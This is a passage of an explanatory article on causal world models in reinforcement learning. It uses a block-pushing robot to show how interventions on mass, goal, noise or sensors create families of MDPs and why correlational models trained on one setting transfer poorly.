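# Causal world models in reinforcement learning: how interventions create new MDPs and why correlational models transfer poorly

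## What are MDPs, world models and interventions?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program called the agent observes its surroundings, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts what happens next given the current state and an action. The agent can use these predictions to plan. A model that is very accurate in the training setting can be badly wrong after the setting changes, for example when a heavy block replaces a light one. Researchers on causal world models study what a model must contain to stay accurate after such changes. They use terms from the theory of Markov decision processes and from causal inference, the study of how to infer the effects of actions from data.

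### The Markov decision process

Take a robot arm that pushes a block across a table towards a marked goal. The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as a tuple ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩:

- S is the set of states. Here a state records the positions and velocities of the arm and the block.
- A is the set of actions, in this case the pushes the arm can make.
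- P is the transition function. For each state and action it gives the probability of every possible next state.
- R is the reward function, for instance 1 when the block reaches the goal and 0 otherwise.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards that arrive later.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the block got to where it is. Whether this holds depends on what the state includes. If the block's mass varies and the state leaves it out, earlier pushes help predict the next one's effect, because a block that barely moved last time is probably heavy. The agent then faces a partially observable MDP.

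A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state. The agent wants a policy with a high expected return, where the return from time t is r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} and so on. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), the discount factor γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which gives the agent a mild incentive to hurry. Ding adds that at least one optimal policy depends only on the current state, provided that the transition and reward functions are Markovian and do not change over time. If somebody swaps the block, the condition that they do not change is broken.

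### Planning with a world model

The agent usually does not know P. It can learn a policy directly by trial and error, or it can fit a world model to recorded transitions and try actions in the model instead of on the table.

The simplest way to plan with a world model is random shooting. The agent starts from the current state, draws, say, a thousand random sequences of ten pushes, runs each through the world model, adds up the predicted rewards, and keeps the sequence with the highest total. In model predictive control, as Murphy describes it, the agent then carries out only the first push of that sequence, observes where the block actually went, and plans again from there. The cross-entropy method improves on blind sampling by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the highest-scoring sequences, sampling new ones from it, and repeating. An agent can also run the world model in the background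 and use the simulated pushes as extra training data for a policy.

All of these methods depend on the model being right about pushes that the agent has not yet made.

### The block as a structural causal model

An MDP's transition function lumps everything that happens between one state and the next into a single distribution. Murphy also writes it as a deterministic function of the state, the action and a random noise term, and remarks that the causality literature calls such a thing a structural equation. A structural causal model (SCM) has one of these equations for every variable. In the notation of Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, each variable X_i gets its value from an assignment

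X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i)

where PA_i are the variable's direct causes (its "parents" in a graph of arrows without cycles) and U_i is noise, independent of the noise in every other equation. The function f_i, or equivalently the conditional distribution P(X_i | PA_i), is the variable's mechanism.

Suppose that a human operator collects the robot's training data by steering the arm, and pushes heavy blocks harder. Four variables describe a single push:

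| Variable | Direct causes | Mechanism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M, mass | none | 1 kg or 2 kg, with equal probability |
| K, friction coefficient | none | 0.5 everywhere on this table |
| F, push force | M | 20 N for a 1 kg block, 40 N for a 2 kg block |
| D, displacement in metres | F, M, K | (0.1·F / M)² / (20·K), plus a little noise with mean zero |

The formula for D comes from basic mechanics. A 0.1-second push gives the block a speed of 0.1·F/M, ignoring friction during the push. Friction then stops the block after a distance of that speed squared divided by 2gK, with g rounded to 10.

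Because each variable depends only on its parents and its own noise, the joint distribution splits into one factor per mechanism:

P(M, K, F, D) = P(M) · P(K) · P(F | M) · P(D | F, M, K)

Probability theory alone does not favour this way of factorising the joint distribution. The chain rule also lets us start from D and work backwards, and the product is just as exact. In *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) give the example of a graph in which slippery pavement comes before rain. This graph can imply exactly the same conditional independencies as the graph that puts rain first, and it works equally well for statistical purposes. The causal factorisation has an advantage over the others only when someone intervenes on the system.

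### Seeing and doing

An intervention is an outside change that sets a variable, or replaces its mechanism, and leaves the other mechanisms as they were. Let the robot push with 40 N whatever the block weighs. This is the intervention do(F = 40). It deletes the factor P(F | M), because the operator's habit no longer determines the force, and it puts the value 40 wherever F appears in the remaining factors:

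P(M, K, D | do(F = 40)) = P(M) · P(K) · P(D | F = 40, M, K)

Any outcome with a different force gets probability zero. This is the truncated factorisation formula. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) define a network of conditional distributions as causal if the formula gives the right answer for every such intervention. On the graph, the intervention erases the arrows into F. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) works out how exactly the erased arrows match the replaced equations, including for graphs with arrows that no equation uses.

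Now compare what happens when an analyst merely picks out the recorded pushes that had a force of 40 N:

P(M, K, D | F = 40) = P(M | F = 40) · P(K) · P(D | F = 40, M, K)

Only the factor for mass differs, but this greatly changes the relationship between force and displacement. In the operator's data, a 40 N push always means a 2 kg block and a 20 N push always means a 1 kg block, and both slide 0.4 m on average. A regression of displacement on force in these records would therefore show that pushing harder has no effect. When the robot sets the force itself, half of the blocks weigh 1 kg whatever the force. The average slide is then 1.0 m at 40 N (1.6 m for the light blocks, 0.4 m for the heavy ones) and 0.25 m at 20 N.

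The same gap can occur in an ordinary-looking MDP. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a shop whose stock is either full or not. A manager decides each day whether to reorder, and unrecorded operating errors influence both that decision and the next day's stock. When the stock is not full and the manager does not reorder, the stock is full the next day with probability 0.1. If an automatic controller imposes "no reorder" in the same state, the probability is 0.82. Either number could be listed in a transition table for that state and action, and a reader could not tell from the table alone whether it describes the manager's own decisions or an intervention.

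Observational data is sometimes enough to work out the effect of an intervention without running the experiment. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) sets out three rules that use the causal graph to rewrite an expression containing do(·) into one without it, which can then be estimated from the data. The rules are complete, meaning that if no sequence of them removes the do(·), the graph and the data together do not determine the effect.

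Judea Pearl, who developed much of this theory, sorts causal questions into three levels, and the answer for a 40 N push differs at each. Association is about what we expect given what we observe. Blocks that the operator pushed with 40 N slid 0.4 m on average. Intervention is about what happens when we act. A block picked at random and pushed with 40 N will slide 1.0 m on average. A counterfactual is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Suppose the operator pushed one block with 20 N and it slid exactly 0.4 m. It must be a 1 kg block, so with the same mass and noise term, it would have slid 1.6 m if pushed with 40 N. Schölkopf and colleagues note that a causal graph with its conditional distributions is enough for association and intervention, but counterfactuals need the full SCM because the noise values must be held fixed.

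### Hard, soft and mixed interventions

A hard intervention fixes a variable at a constant. For example, do(M = 2) means that someone puts a 2 kg block on the table every time. This removes the factor P(M) but leaves the others unchanged, including the operator's habit of pushing heavy blocks with 40 N. Mass strongly affects sliding, but the average slide is still 0.4 m because the operator's stronger push compensates for the heavier block.

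A soft intervention replaces a variable's conditional distribution with another one. For example, if someone waxes the table, K now falls between 0.2 and 0.3, depending on how evenly they applied the wax. The new mechanism may have different parents, as long as the graph has no cycles. Bareinboim and colleagues treat a change of policy as a soft intervention, because deploying a new policy replaces the mechanism that chooses actions and leaves the environment's mechanisms unchanged. Reinforcement learning therefore involves many soft interventions even when nobody changes the environment.

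Richens and Everitt also define mixtures, in which the intervention is chosen at random. If a colleague swaps in a 2 kg block with probability 0.3 and otherwise leaves the table alone, the resulting distribution is the average of the distributions for the two cases, with weights 0.3 and 0.7. Adding random error to a sensor reading is also a mixture, made up of many small shifts of that reading. They call each shift a local intervention, which transforms the value a variable would otherwise have had (for example, by adding 3, halving it or setting it to a constant) without depending on any other variable in the model. Local interventions are convenient in proofs because one can define them without knowing the causal graph.

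Some changes don't fit any of these descriptions well. Richens and Everitt mention adding new variables to the environment, and selection bias, where some cases are more likely than others to end up in the data.

### Independent mechanisms

Deleting one factor and keeping the others is valid only if the others do not change. This assumption is called the principle of independent causal mechanisms. As Schölkopf and colleagues state it, the data-generating process consists of autonomous modules. Changing one mechanism does not change any other, and knowing one gives no information about another.

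Their example is a set of weather stations. Altitude affects temperature, and the distribution of altitudes differs between Austria and Switzerland, but altitude should determine temperature in nearly the same way in both countries. The factor P(temperature | altitude) therefore carries over from one country to the other, while P(altitude | temperature) does not. From this they derive a further hypothesis, called the sparse mechanism shift, that small changes in the world tend to alter only a few factors of the causal factorisation but may alter most factors of any other factorisation.

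The idea comes largely from econometrics. In the 1940s Trygve Haavelmo assumed that an economist could change one equation of a model and leave the rest invariant. The historian of economics Kevin Hoover credits Herbert Simon with the criterion that the true causal order is the one that stays invariant under the right sort of intervention. Pearl later made this kind of autonomy central to the general theory of causation.

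It is still an assumption about the world, and it can fail for some choices of variables or some ways of intervening. If someone makes the block heavier by gluing a lead plate to its underside, the friction changes too. This intervention is no longer just do(M = 2), and a model that treats it that way will mispredict the slide even if all its equations were correct.

### Correlational and causal world models

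A correlational model is fitted to predict well on its training distribution, but nothing ties its inputs to the true causes. The rule "every block slides 0.4 m, whatever the force" is an extreme case because it fits the operator's records very well but is useless to the robot. A causal world model has parts that correspond to the environment's mechanisms, so it also predicts the results of interventions. For the block, it would represent friction separately from the law of sliding, so if someone waxed the table, only the friction value would need to change.

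Correctly predicting the effects of the agent's own actions is a weaker property than this. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) gives conditions under which a prediction of the next state from the current state and action equals the effect of do(action). Roughly, the data must cover the actions in question, and either the actions were randomised or no unrecorded variable influences both action and outcome once the state is known. A world model trained on random pushes of 1 kg blocks can meet these conditions without representing mass.

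Definitions of "causal world model" differ in scope, but the four below all involve interventions. Richens and Everitt mean a network of causal conditional distributions over the environment's variables. Kori and Russo also include the agent's utility function and a map from raw images to objects and their relations. *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence* (2026) defines it as a learned approximation of the SCM, in contrast to conventional models that capture only the statistics of transitions. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026), which deals with agents built on language models, uses the term for a set of dependencies that the system recovers by intervening and recording the responses.

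"Causal" can also refer only to the order of time. In *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a robot controller that predicts the next video frames and then infers the actions that would produce them. They call it causal because its architecture prevents later chunks of video from influencing the prediction of earlier ones, but a model with this property can still be correlational.

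## How does an intervention turn one MDP into a family of MDPs?

The tuple ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩ has no entry for the mass of the block. A light block and a heavy block give two different transition functions, and nothing in the notation relates one to the other. To describe an intervention, we have to take the settings that lie buried in P and R and write them as inputs:

- next state: s' = f(s, a, c, u)
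- reward: r = r(s', a, g)
- observation: o = o(s, v)

Here s is the state, a is the action, and c is the context, meaning the environment's settings, including the goal g. The random terms u and v are noise in the motion and the sensor, respectively. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Reinforcement Learning* that every MDP, fully or partially observable, can take this form without extra assumptions. For example, if a push fails half the time, u can be a random number between 0 and 1, and the function moves the block if u is above 0.5 and leaves it in place otherwise.

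When the equations are written separately, an outside change often replaces only one of them. The driving examples in this table come from *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021).

| What changes | Block | Self-driving car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transition function f | A heavier block | A different road surface |
| Distribution of the motion noise u | Pushes that sometimes fail | |
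| Reward r | A moved goal | A different destination |
| Observation o, or its noise v | A worse sensor | Different weather or lighting |
| Starting states | The block starts elsewhere | A different location |

The reward equation takes the state after the push as its input. If it took the state before the push, it would have to repeat the law of motion to determine whether the block arrives, and a heavier block would then change both f and r. The number of equations an intervention changes therefore depends partly on how we write the model.

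### The contextual MDP

*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) calls such a family a contextual MDP. It defines a contextual MDP as a tuple (C, S, A, M(c)), where C is the set of contexts, S and A are the states and actions that all the MDPs share, and M is a function that maps each context c to an ordinary MDP with its own transition probabilities, rewards and starting distribution. In the paper's motivating example, the context is a website visitor's age, gender and device, which affect how the visitor responds to content and advertisements but do not change during the visit.

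Hallak and colleagues object to adding the context to the state because this produces separate chains of states with no transitions between them. With two contexts and 100 states, the combined transition matrix for one action has 200 × 200 = 40,000 entries. Half of them are zero because a visitor never changes age group during a visit, so two separate matrices need only 20,000 entries in total.

Kirk and colleagues do put the context into the state, but they forbid it to change. Their version of the contextual MDP is the tuple

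(S, A, O, R, T, C, φ, p(s|c), p(c))

where O is the set of observations, T is the transition function, φ is the observation function, p(s|c) is the distribution of starting states in context c, and p(c) is the distribution of contexts. R, T and φ all take the context as an input. Fixing the context at one value gives a single member of the family, which they call a context-MDP. Hallak and colleagues make no assumption about how often each context occurs, and even allow an adversary to choose it. The distribution p(c) lets Kirk and colleagues describe training and testing as two choices of contexts from the same family. In Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, the context is the number that generates a level. The usual protocol trains a policy on 200 levels and tests it on the full range.

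Neither definition requires the members to have much in common. Kirk and colleagues observe that it is easy to construct a contextual MDP in which experience of some contexts is useless in the others. When interventions generate the family, its members share mechanisms. Suppose that the block's mass, its goal and its rate of failed pushes can each take ten values. The family then contains 1,000 MDPs but only 30 settings of individual mechanisms, and an agent that has learned those 30 can combine them to form any of the 1,000. Procgen level numbers don't allow this kind of reuse, since changing the number can rearrange the whole level at once.

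The mass has no causes inside the environment, so the context-MDP with m = 2 is the same MDP that results from do(m = 2). Richens and Everitt describe a general version in which each variable has an extra parent that records whether and how someone has intervened on it. Conditioning on this parent has the same effect as intervening on the variable.

Researchers have restricted the family in different ways:

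- *Provably Efficient Causal Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Systematic Generalization* (2022) considers a "universe" of infinitely many MDPs without rewards. They share states, actions and starting distribution, and only their transitions vary. The agent must be able to take any MDP from the universe and any reward function, and produce a policy whose value is within ε of the best. Because the set is infinite, the paper also assumes a common causal structure behind all the transition models.
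- Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, study families with the same underlying states and dynamics but different observations, as when the same robot gets a new camera. ("Block" here has nothing to do with wooden blocks.)
- Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *AdaRL*, allow transitions, rewards and observations all to vary, but force every difference between members into a short list of numbers.

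The *AdaRL* model resembles the three equations above but is more detailed. Each component of the state has its own function f_i. Binary masks specify which state components and "change factors" enter that function, and whether the action does. The functions and masks are the same throughout the family. Only the change factors differ, with one group each for transitions, observations and rewards. If an arrow in the causal graph exists in just one environment, the mask has to include it in all of them, and the change factor switches it off in the others.

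A family can also be divided by type of context. *Before We Adapt* (Mesbah and Wu, 2026) separates behavioural context, the rules by which the environment responds to the agent, from physical context, such as layout and location. In its grid of rooms, "forward" always moves the agent one cell unless something blocks the way, while the walls differ from room to room. Mesbah and Wu stress that either type of context can affect transitions, rewards or observations, and that a change of context need not affect all three.

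### What the agent can change and what it cannot

*CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark built around a simulated robot with three fingers, distinguishes two sources of change. The agent alters the state indirectly, through its actions, so it can push a block to a new position but cannot change the block's mass. An experimenter can set any variable directly, including variables the agent cannot affect, such as gravity and mass.

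The agent's action and the experimenter's change to the mass are both interventions in the formal sense. The action moves the agent from one state to another within a single MDP, while changing the mass puts the agent in a different MDP, where the same push from the same state leads to a different next state.

The experimenter can also intervene on the position, and the effect depends on how long the intervention lasts. If someone picks the block up and puts it down at x = 3, every mechanism stays the same and the agent continues from a different state. Ahmed and colleagues note that the usual benchmark setting amounts to making this kind of intervention at the start of each episode. If someone bolts the block to the table at x = 3, pushes no longer move it, so the transition function is different.

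Whether a variable is part of the state or a fixed parameter of the MDP depends on whether the agent can change it. If the robot has a supply of lead weights, it can change the mass, so the mass becomes part of the state.

### Five interventions on one block

In a simplified version of the task, the state is a single number, the block's position x. The block starts at x = 0 and the goal is at g = 4. A push of size a, between 0 and 4, moves the block forward by a/m, where m is the block's mass. The agent gets a reward of 1 when the block lands on the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other push. The discount factor is 0.9. Pushes only move the block forward, so a block that overshoots cannot return to the goal.

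With m = 1 the rule a = g − x succeeds in one push, for a return of 1.

Under do(m = 2), the old rule's first push of 4 takes the block to 2, the next push of 2 takes it to 3, and the next push of 1 takes it to 3.5. Each push halves the remaining gap, so the block never reaches the goal. The right action is now a = 2(g − x), capped at 4, which takes the block to 2 and then to 4. The return is 0.9 because the reward comes on the second push. Both rules make the same first push because of the cap, so an observer couldn't tell them apart until the second. A real task would accept a near miss, but the old rule would still be slower. If anything within 0.1 of the goal counts, it needs six pushes instead of two.

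Under do(g = 2), with the mass back at 1, every push moves the block as before, so a perfect model of the motion stays perfect. But the best first push is now 2. An agent that has learned "push with 4 − x" therefore sends the block permanently past the goal, while one that can see g and has learned "push with g − x" needs no change.

Next, let each push do nothing with probability 0.5. The best action is still g − x, because a failed push leaves the block where it was and the agent can try again. The agent needs two pushes on average. The expected return is 0.5 + 0.5²·0.9 + 0.5³·0.9² + …, or about 0.91.

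Motion noise can change the best action. Suppose instead that each push has a 50% chance of going twice as far as intended. Pushing with 4 now reaches the goal half the time and otherwise overshoots, for a return of 0.5. Pushing with 2 reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leaves the block at 2, where a push of 1 has the same odds of reaching the goal. That policy has a return of 0.91. The agent should aim short because it can't recover from overshooting.

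Finally, suppose the sensor reads 1 too high. If an agent uses the reading in place of x, it pushes with 3, sees a reading of 4, and stops at 3.

| Setting | Best push at x = 0 | Best push at x = 2 | Return of the old rule, a = 4 − x | Best possible return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| m = 1, g = 4, no noise | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| do(m = 2) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| do(g = 2) | 2 | Already there | 0 | 1 |
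| Half of pushes fail | 4 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Half of pushes go twice as far | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| Sensor reads 1 too high | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

### When the agent cannot see the context

So far the right policy for each MDP has been easy to state because we knew which MDP it was. For the masses and goals in this example, one rule, pushing with m(g − x) capped at 4, covers the whole family. But the agent needs to know m to use it. In Kirk and colleagues' definition, a contextual MDP is an ordinary MDP only if the agent observes the context. If the context is hidden, so is part of the state, and the family as a whole is a partially observable MDP, though each member may still be an ordinary MDP on its own.

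Put the goal at 2 and let the mass be 1 or 2 with equal probability, fixed for the episode but invisible. If the agent knew the mass it could always finish in one push, with a push of 2 for the light block and 4 for the heavy one. Without that knowledge it has three sensible options:

- Push with 4. The heavy block arrives and the light one overshoots, for an expected return of 0.5.
- Make a small test push, work out the mass, and finish on the second push. The return is 0.9.
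- Push with 2. The light block arrives at once. The heavy one stops at 1, which reveals its mass, and a second push of 2 finishes the job. The expected return is 0.5·1 + 0.5·0.9 = 0.95.

The third option is the best, but it requires memory. At x = 1 the correct push is 1 for a light block and 2 for a heavy one, and the agent cannot tell from the position alone which block it has. It has to remember that a push of 2 moved the block by only 1.

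The environment draws the context, here the block's mass, only once, but it redraws noise at each step. Treating the unknown mass as noise therefore gives the right prediction for the first push, where a push of 2 moves the block by 1 or by 2 with equal probability, but the wrong prediction for every later push. A planner that makes this mistake always pushes with g − x, because it believes the next push has an even chance of moving the block the full distance. It expects a return of 0.91 but gets 0.5, since the light block arrives at once and the heavy block never does.

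Kirk and colleagues discuss the opposite approach, which is to treat all the randomness in a simulator as context by counting the random seed as a setting. They reject it because nobody controls the seed of the real world.

A hidden context is in one respect easier to deal with than a general partially observable problem. Hallak and colleagues point out that the context fixes all the transitions together, so in the noiseless example a single push reveals how every other push will work. They also note that, compared with an agent that knows the context from the start, the agent is certain to lose some reward in every new episode until it identifies the context, so total regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Here the loss is 0.05 per episode on average, or 5 over a hundred episodes, however well the agent knows the family. How agents infer a hidden context in practice is closely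 connected to training on varied environments.

### When the intervention comes in mid-episode

Kirk and colleagues define a contextual MDP so that any transition that changes the context has probability zero. Swapping the block halfway through an episode therefore falls outside their definition. Experimenters do this anyway, and with the *CausalWorld* software they can intervene either at the start of an episode or at any step within it.

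Such a swap can change the optimal policy even before it happens. If the goal is at 6 and m = 1, the agent needs two pushes, and any first push between 2 and 4 works equally well because the second can cover the remaining distance. But if someone will replace the block with one of mass 2 after the first push, the second push can move the block by at most 2, so only a first push of 4 allows the agent to reach the goal in two pushes. An agent that follows an optimal policy for m = 1 and switches to one for m = 2 after the swap may start with a push of 2, in which case it will need three pushes in total.

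If the context changes according to a fixed rule that depends only on the current state, context and action, we can move it into the state and give it its own transition function. The result is an ordinary MDP if the agent can see the context, and a partially observable one if it cannot. An experimenter who intervenes at an arbitrary moment follows no such rule. The episode then consists of two MDPs, one before the intervention and one after, and what the agent learned about a hidden context in the first misleads it in the second. *AdaRL* cannot represent this change because its change factors are constant within each environment. *Factored Adaptation for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore extends the model to cover change factors that evolve over time.

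Mesbah and Wu keep the context fixed within each task, but the tasks arrive in a sequence, and each context may depend on earlier ones. For example, a warehouse robot might receive heavier goods every December. The agent therefore cannot treat the contexts as independent draws.

### Which interventions change the best policy?

*AdaRL* answers this by working backwards from the reward. A state component or change factor matters if it has an arrow into the reward or into a state component that matters. Huang and colleagues prove that, if the graph correctly reflects the dependencies in the data, these components and factors are the smallest set sufficient for learning a policy across the whole family.

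The block's mass matters because it affects its position, which affects the reward. The goal matters because it enters the reward directly. The block's colour doesn't matter because it affects only the camera image.

The rule identifies changes that could matter, but the graph alone can't show whether they change the best push, which also depends on the numbers. The chance that a push fails has an arrow into position, so it counts as relevant, yet g − x remains the best push at any failure rate below 100%. Changing the failure rate within that range changes only the policy's value. Doubling half of the pushes acts through the same arrow but changes the best push from 4 to 2.

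Huang and colleagues state that if only the observation function changes, such as when the cart in a pole-balancing task changes colour, the best policy stays the same. This is true of a policy that takes the underlying state as its input, but the agent has only observations. With the faulty sensor, it must learn to subtract 1 from the reading before it can apply the original policy. In *AdaRL*, a separate network that receives the change factors infers the state. If the sensor becomes so noisy that no processing can recover x, the agent may also have to act differently, for instance by aiming short to avoid an overshoot.

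Some work excludes the harder cases from testing. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that an intervention on a causal variable, such as fixing the angle of a robot's joint, changes the dynamics and so changes the value function that the agent is trying to predict. It therefore assumes that the test environments differ only in spurious variables, although it allows interventions on causes of the reward during training. Richens and Everitt's theorem instead assumes that at least two environments in the family have different optimal policies, because otherwise an agent could follow one policy everywhere without needing to know what had changed. A family that varied only in the rate of failed pushes would not meet this condition.

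The distinction between a changed policy and a changed value also affects how to score an agent. Ahmed and colleagues describe an agent as generalising well if it performs equally well after an intervention. Kirk and colleagues define a generalisation gap as the return in the training contexts minus the return in the test contexts, but warn that a random policy can have a gap of zero. By either measure, an agent looks slightly worse once its pushes start to fail, although no agent could do better. Under do(m = 2), even a perfect agent drops from 1 to 0.9. Regret avoids this problem because it compares the agent with the best policy in the new MDP. The old rule's regret is 0 when half of the pushes fail and 0.9 when the block is heavy.

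### Shifts that are not interventions on the existing variables

Suppose someone places a brick on the table between the block and the goal. No value of m, g or the noise level describes a brick. The block's position now depends on a variable that the model does not contain, so there is no variable to intervene on. If the model had included "position of the brick", with "no brick" as its usual value, placing the brick would have been an ordinary intervention. Whether a shift counts as an intervention therefore depends on the choice of variables. The formal frameworks can represent only changes that their designers foresaw. Mesbah and Wu let the available states and actions differ between contexts, but only as subsets of global sets fixed in advance, and *AdaRL* can switch on an arrow only if the mask already has an entry for it.

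Selection bias, by contrast, changes the records but not the world. Suppose one coin flip sets the push to 2 or 4, and a second, independent flip sets the block's mass to 1 or 2. The lab keeps only the records in which the block moved by exactly 2. These are the records with a push of 2 on a light block or a push of 4 on a heavy one, since the other two combinations move the block by 1 or by 4. In the remaining records, push and mass are perfectly correlated. Richens and Everitt represent such cases by conditioning the data on an additional variable, here "the lab kept this record".

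An intervention could have produced identical records if an experimenter had deliberately paired light blocks with gentle pushes and heavy blocks with hard ones. Richens and Everitt note that mixtures of interventions can produce any distribution over the existing variables. The two explanations lead to different predictions for the next push. If the experimenter is still pairing blocks and pushes this way, a push of 4 will meet a heavy block and move it by 2. If the lab only threw records away, the block is equally likely to be light or heavy, so a push of 4 will move it by 4 half the time.

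## Why can two models agree on the training data and disagree after an intervention?

Suppose that a workshop paints every light block (m = 1) blue and every heavy block (m = 2) red. The robot pushes thousands of these blocks and records the mass, the colour, the size of the push a and the distance moved. Two world models fit the records:

- The mass model predicts that the block moves by a/m.
- The colour model predicts that a blue block moves by a and a red one by a/2.

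Both models have zero error on every record. Then someone paints a light block red. For a push of 4, the colour model predicts a movement of 2, but the block moves by 4.

Painting is an intervention on colour that overrides the workshop's rule, P(colour | mass), without changing the law of motion. The mass model doesn't use colour, so it stays correct without new data. This is the main argument for building a world model from the state variables that cause the motion. Other variables may predict the motion equally well in training, but only because of another mechanism, such as the workshop's painting rule, that can change while the law of motion stays the same.

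### Why more records don't help

The records contain only two of the four combinations of mass and colour. A dataset's support is the set of state and action combinations that occur in it, and a lightweight red block is outside that set. Training error is an average over the support, so the two models would still have the same training error after a million more records from the same workshop.

In fact, infinitely many models tie. Let L be +1 for a light block and −1 for a heavy one, and let B be +1 for blue and −1 for red. For a push of 4, the formula

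predicted movement = 3 + w·L + (1 − w)·B

is right about every training block whatever the value of w. For a light block painted red it predicts 2 + 2w, which is correct only if w = 1. A least-squares fit that breaks ties in favour of small weights chooses w = 1/2 and predicts 3. So it isn't enough to give the model the mass as an input. The model must also put no weight on the colour.

A small simulation in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* shows the same effect. The reward is a linear function of the first two of three state variables, and the third is a noisy copy of the second's previous value. A linear predictor that received only the first two variables still had zero generalisation error when the experimenter set the third to fixed values. A predictor that received all three had put some weight on the third, and its error grew with the size of the intervention.

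This is a problem of identifiability, which concerns what a given kind of data can determine in principle. In the strictest sense, a class of models is identifiable if no two different models in it imply the same data distribution. Kori and Russo consider this too strict for world models because some differences are harmless. For instance, two models might store the red and blue blocks in opposite slots but make identical predictions and decisions. Kori and Russo instead require that models which match on the data differ only in ways that don't affect their intended use. By that standard, the mass and colour models are interchangeable as long as no one repaints a block.

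The survey *World Models* (2026) calls non-identifiability the core bottleneck for counterfactual reasoning, and adds that it is worst for actions far from those of the behaviour policy, the policy that collected the data. *Physically Viable World Models* (2026) lists what might remove the ambiguity: full access to the state, rich interventions, data gathered specifically to identify the system, or strong physical assumptions. For the painted blocks, a single push of a red light block would be enough to rule out the colour model. (When a hidden variable influences the choice of push as well as its outcome, there is a further ambiguity, which depends on how the agent chose its actions.)

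### When is a correlation worth using?

If the mass is available, colour doesn't improve the prediction. But suppose the mass is hidden and the two masses are equally common. A push of 4 moves the block by 4 or by 2. A model that ignores colour does best by predicting 3, which is off by 1 every time, so its squared error is 1, compared with 0 for the colour model.

If a fraction q of the blocks of each mass have the wrong colour, the colour model is off by 2 on those blocks, so its mean squared error is 4q. It beats the model that ignores colour when q is below 1/4.

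A model refitted to the new mixture of blocks does better still. It predicts 4 − 2q for a blue block and 2 + 2q for a red one, and its squared error is 4q(1 − q), which never exceeds 1. Using colour therefore harms the model's predictions only if it keeps an old value of q after somebody has changed how the blocks are painted.

The threshold for acting on the colour can be much lower than the threshold for predicting with it. In the earlier task with the goal at 2 and a hidden mass, an agent that ignores colour can expect a return of 0.95. An agent that trusts the colour gives red blocks a push of 4 and blue ones a push of 2. A blue block that is heavy needs a second push, but a red block that is light overshoots the goal permanently. This agent's expected return is 1 − 0.55q.

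| Fraction with the wrong colour, q | Squared error, colour model | Squared error, colour ignored | Return, colour trusted | Return, colour ignored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.945 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.725 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

The agent should stop trusting the colour once q passes 1/11, or about 9%, even though the colour model still predicts better until q reaches 25%.

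A causal world model can also use the colour. It treats colour as evidence about the hidden mass, and mass as the cause of the motion. It stores the painting rule separately from the law of motion, so if it is told that someone has repainted the blocks, it needs to change only the painting rule. The first push then reveals the mass, and after that the colour adds no useful information.

Schölkopf and colleagues give an example of a correlation that is useful for prediction but not for action. The number of storks in a European country is a reasonable predictor of its birth rate, but releasing more storks would not raise the birth rate.

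### Properties that never varied

Next, suppose every block in training has m = 1. The formulas a/m, a, a·m and a/m² all fit the records perfectly. For a push of 4 on a block with m = 2, they predict movements of 2, 4, 8 and 1.

Unlike the painted blocks, this example has no spurious correlation, because the mass never varied and so could not correlate with anything. For the painted blocks, it is enough to know that paint has no effect on motion. Here, even a correct causal graph doesn't help, because an arrow from mass to movement shows that mass matters but not how. No learning method can choose among the four formulas from these records without a further assumption, such as Newton's second law.

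The same limit applies to the mass model if it was trained only on masses of 1 and 2. The formula a(3 − m)/2 agrees with a/m at both masses, but it predicts that the block won't move at m = 3 and will move backwards at m = 4. A model that uses the right causes can handle familiar values in new combinations, such as a light block in red paint, but it also needs the right formula to handle new values.

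Irrelevant properties can also be constant in training. If every block is blue, we can't tell from the data whether colour matters. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* uses such a case in a proof. When an irrelevant variable has the same value in all training environments, a representation that keeps it and one that drops it are equally good there, but the one that keeps it can fail once its value changes.

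*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) points out that a supervised learner with no data from the test setting has to assume that some statistical relationships are the same there as in training.

### Factored and entangled transition models

So far the model has predicted only the block's movement. A real transition model predicts many components of the state at once, and its internal structure determines how many of those predictions become wrong after an intervention.

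Add the robot's battery to the state. A push of size a uses a units of charge, whatever the block weighs. In training m = 1, so the block also moves by a. Here are two ways to write the transition model, where x is the position, b is the charge, and primes mark the next state:

- factored by direct causes: P(x' | x, a) · P(b' | b, a)
- entangled: P(x' | x, a) · P(b' | b, x, x')

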